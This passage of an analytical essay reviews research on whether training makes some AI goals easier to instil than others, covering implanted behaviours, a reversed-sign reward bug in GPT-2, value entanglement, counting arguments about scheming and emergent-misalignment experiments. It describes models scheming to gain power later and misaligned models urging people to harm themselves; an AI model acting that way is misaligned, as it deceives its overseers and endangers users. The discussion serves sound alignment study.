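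Each behaviour was trained with the same number of examples, and that number was enough to instil a concern for animals, a loyalty that most people would consider treacherous, and a tenderness towards objects that most people would consider silly. If worthless aims needed ten times as much training as worthy ones, training should have failed for some of these.

But a fixed recipe that works for every behaviour can hide differences in how much training each one needs. If one behaviour needed 500 conversations and another needed 2,500, both would succeed with 3,000. The behaviours also differ in how often they come up and how easy they are to notice, so a difference in strength would be hard to interpret. The models also play a character called PRISM-4, whose name appears in their instructions. Just as an actor can play a miser without becoming less generous, a model may be treating an implanted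 behaviour more as part of a role than as a final goal.

Success at implanting a behaviour also doesn't measure general ability. Half of the conversations in the first method were there to keep the model normal on most inputs, so the method is meant to produce an able model with one peculiarity. Keeping the peculiarity from spreading takes extra work, as in Soligo and colleagues' work on narrow misalignment. The work would presumably be similar for a peculiarity that everyone approved of.

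### A reversed sign

An older accident comes closer to changing only a model's goal. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in ways that people liked. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between continuations, then trained GPT-2 to get higher scores from it. A penalty kept GPT-2's writing close to ordinary English.

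A code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed natural. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it, however innocent the opening. The developers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

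Reversing the goal seems not to have made training much harder. The network, human judgements and method were the same as in the intended run. Training used people's judgements of what was bad, and the model became fluent at producing the opposite of what they wanted.

Ziegler and colleagues were reporting a mistake, so they had no reason to compare the two runs step by step. The episode is good evidence that skill at writing English doesn't depend on wanting to please the reader. But writing a paragraph takes very little planning, so the episode is weak evidence about an agent that has to pursue a goal for years.

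### Values absorbed from human text

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* claims that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. A language model chooses its next few words by estimating, from human writing, what would plausibly follow. Most authors express views that their readers will find acceptable, so the model picks up their values along with their knowledge. It will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it might propose new molecular techniques, but it would never suggest feeding people into the factory.

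The paper adds that this mixing of knowledge and values is useful. No real agent can examine every possible plan, since even a game of chess allows about 30^60 sequences of moves. An agent must therefore decide what to ignore, a difficulty cognitive scientists call the frame problem. On this view, people solve it because their values direct their attention to what matters, and language models solve it by using the same values. Forcing a model to judge everything by the number of paperclips would bring the problem back and make the model less intelligent.

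The first part of this argument fairly describes how models trained on human text behave by default. The best reply is that their values come from that text, so the argument explains why these models have them but not why any intelligent system must. The strong thesis is not about which values a network learns from human text.

The claim is too strong even for language models. The models that told people to electrocute themselves had learned from much the same human writing as other models, and a few thousand examples of bad code were enough to change their answers. Human writing contains threats and swindles as well as condemnations of them, and a good predictor of text has to be able to produce all of these. For each question, Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness of a misaligned model's answer with that of the original model's answer before anyone had trained it to be helpful.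 On their two larger sets of questions, the correlation averaged about 0.3, which suggests that some of the bad answers come partly from tendencies the model already had.

The frame problem is a more serious argument, because it would apply to any intelligent machine, but it depends on two different senses of "values". An agent needs some sense of what is relevant, or it will spend its time on irrelevant facts about sunspots and nesting birds, but it doesn't follow that it needs a sense of what is right. AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, and it ignores nearly all of the 30^60 possible move sequences because it has learned which moves are promising. Its sense of relevance concerns only winning at chess. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn from experience that steel prices usually matter to its goal and that birds usually don't.

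An agent with non-human goals may learn what matters for those goals less efficiently than an agent with human values, because people have already written a great deal about what matters to people. An agent that shares human interests can use this writing directly, while one with other interests would have to adapt it and would lose some efficiency if much of the advice were irrelevant. The loss is probably small for an agent whose goal is to make paperclips, because engineers have also written a great deal about steel.

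### Value entanglement

If models absorb knowledge and values together, they may also confuse them. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models can distinguish moral worth from grammatical quality and from price. They wrote four versions of each of 17 sentences about actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, with more grammatical errors in each successive version. In a second set, the grammar stayed correct but each sentence mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch worth $25 or $7,500. Each set had 68 sentences, in which moral worth was unrelated to grammar or price.

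People rated the sentences for morality and for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, and the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.05. Many models confused the two. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, which gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Its estimates of an object's economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the action described, and of only 0.2 to 0.3 with the object's actual price.

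The models' moral ratings agreed very closely with people's and hardly depended on grammar or price, but moral value affected their judgements of both. The correlation was still 0.40 when Cho and colleagues chose versions of the sentences that were equally predictable to the model at each level of grammar. This suggests that the effect does not arise only because crimes and bad grammar are both rare in the text the model was trained on.

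Cho and colleagues then looked inside some of the models. A network represents each sentence it processes as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They compared the average points for virtuous and harmful actions and found a direction in this space that corresponds to morality. Removing that direction while the model was running had no reliable effect, so they instead reversed each sentence's position along it.

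As expected, flipping the direction made moral ratings worse. In Qwen2.5 7B, their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68 at some layers. But the model became better at judging grammar, and the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

These results support Jessica Taylor's suspicion that minds which learn from experience may not separate values neatly from facts. The mixing already appeared in models trained only to predict text, so later training to be helpful didn't cause it. But Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes partly from the word "good", which people apply to deeds, meals and sentences alike. They also suggest that emergent misalignment spreads so easily because these models already represent different kinds of badness in similar ways.

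However, the mixing made the models worse at their work. Interfering with their representation of morality improved two factual judgements, although Railton suggested that moral sensitivity and responsiveness to evidence may have a common root. The intervention changed how a model represented the moral quality of a sentence but left its goal unchanged, so it is very different from giving an agent a new goal. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if moral blindness spread to other judgements.

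The entanglement isn't universal either. People don't show it in these ratings, and the large closed models that Cho and colleagues tested didn't show it in their behaviour, although some smaller closed ones did. Across the models, it was almost unrelated to the number of weights but similar within each model family, so something about how each developer trains its models probably matters more than size.

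### Counting the goals that fit the training

Training can only reward behaviour, and many different goals would lead to the same behaviour during training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considered goals that would lead a model to scheme, which means behaving well in training because this will help it gain power later. An agent that wanted to make paperclips or calculate pi could have this motive. Far fewer goals would make a model behave well for the reason its developers intended, and Carlsmith thought this gave some reason to expect scheming. He called the argument "hazy", because he didn't claim that each goal was equally likely.

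Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. Suppose a network has learned to label 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs and is then shown 100 new ones. There are 2^100 ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with labeling the old ones perfectly. Only one is entirely correct, and the average one is right half the time. Counting these labelings would lead us to expect the network to do no better than chance, but trained networks often label new photographs very well. Training is evidently much more likely to produce some of the solutions that fit the data than others.

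Belrose and Pope also objected to the idea that a model has a separate part for its goal, which training fills with one goal from a long list. They thought that describing a model's goals is a way of summarising how it behaves in various situations, which would mean there is no list of goals to count.

In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they should have counted programs, or settings of the weights, instead of patterns of behaviour. Far more settings produce a simple pattern than a complicated one, so counting settings resembles using the simplicity prior, and it correctly predicts that networks will cope with new photographs. Hubinger thought that a counting argument for scheming could still work on this basis, but it would depend on whether a schemer is simpler than an honest model, which nobody has measured.

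The photograph example refutes any argument that treats all patterns of behaviour as equally likely. It doesn't show which goals training is more likely to produce, and emergent misalignment shows that these aren't always the goals developers want. The dispute is about which goals training is likely to produce, so it doesn't affect the absolute reading. It could count against the comparative reading, because if training is more likely to produce one goal than another of the same length and tractability, the two goals aren't on equal terms for networks.

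### The comparison that nobody has made

Testing that would require pairs of objectives that are equally long to state and equally easy to achieve, and differ only in moral worth. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) comes closest, though Rao, Gong and colleagues had a different purpose. They took 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer, and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. In other runs, they started with the safe answers.

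Throughout training, they recorded the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly each batch of examples pushes on the weights. The gradient was smaller with the safe answers. The misaligned model recovered quickly, after about 40 safe examples, and then seemed to resist a second round of risky ones.

The apparent advantage of good behaviour seems to come at least partly from answer length. Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again after all. The difference in gradients may have had a similarly mundane cause. The model's starting point also matters. Its developers had already trained it to be helpful, so training on the safe answers restored behaviour it had already learned, while training on the risky answers had to change that behaviour.

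Zhang and colleagues made another pair of training sets from real answers to chemistry questions on an online forum, one with the most popular answer to each question and the other with the least popular. Training on the unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but training on the popular ones also caused some. Decent training material can therefore have some of the same effects, and a proper comparison would have to subtract them.

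A better experiment could use three objectives in each group. In a simulated warehouse, for example, an agent might have to deliver medicine to patients, keep medicine from the same patients, or arrange the boxes in a pattern that matters to nobody. Without the third objective, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a difference came from cruelty or from strangeness. The experimenter would adjust the layout until all three objectives were equally hard for a conventional planning program that has no information about patients. Each objective would have instructions of the same length and the same amount of feedback.

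The measurements would be

- how many examples and how much computing the agent needs to reach a given rate of success
- how much the weights have to change
- how well the agent then does on unrelated tests of reasoning
- whether it keeps its objective through later training on something neutral.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the same model could become misaligned in one run and not in the next. If the pointless objective took 2% more computing than the kind one, it would therefore take many runs with different random choices to detect the difference.

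Choosing the starting point is the hardest part. An agent that learns only from the simulation doesn't know what a patient is. If two tasks differ only in what the experimenter calls the boxes, it will learn both at the same rate, and we will learn nothing from the experiment. The agent has to understand that one objective is cruel and another pointless. Today, the obvious way to teach it this is to train it on human writing, which also teaches it to talk like people who prefer kindness.

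An experimenter could partly get round this by starting from several models with different histories, including some never trained to be helpful and some already fine-tuned towards harm. If kindness were easier to train than other goals only in the models that began closest to it, their history would explain the difference. If it were easier to train in all of them, and the gap grew as the models became more capable, that would be the first real sign from neural networks that intelligence itself makes some goals easier to train than others.
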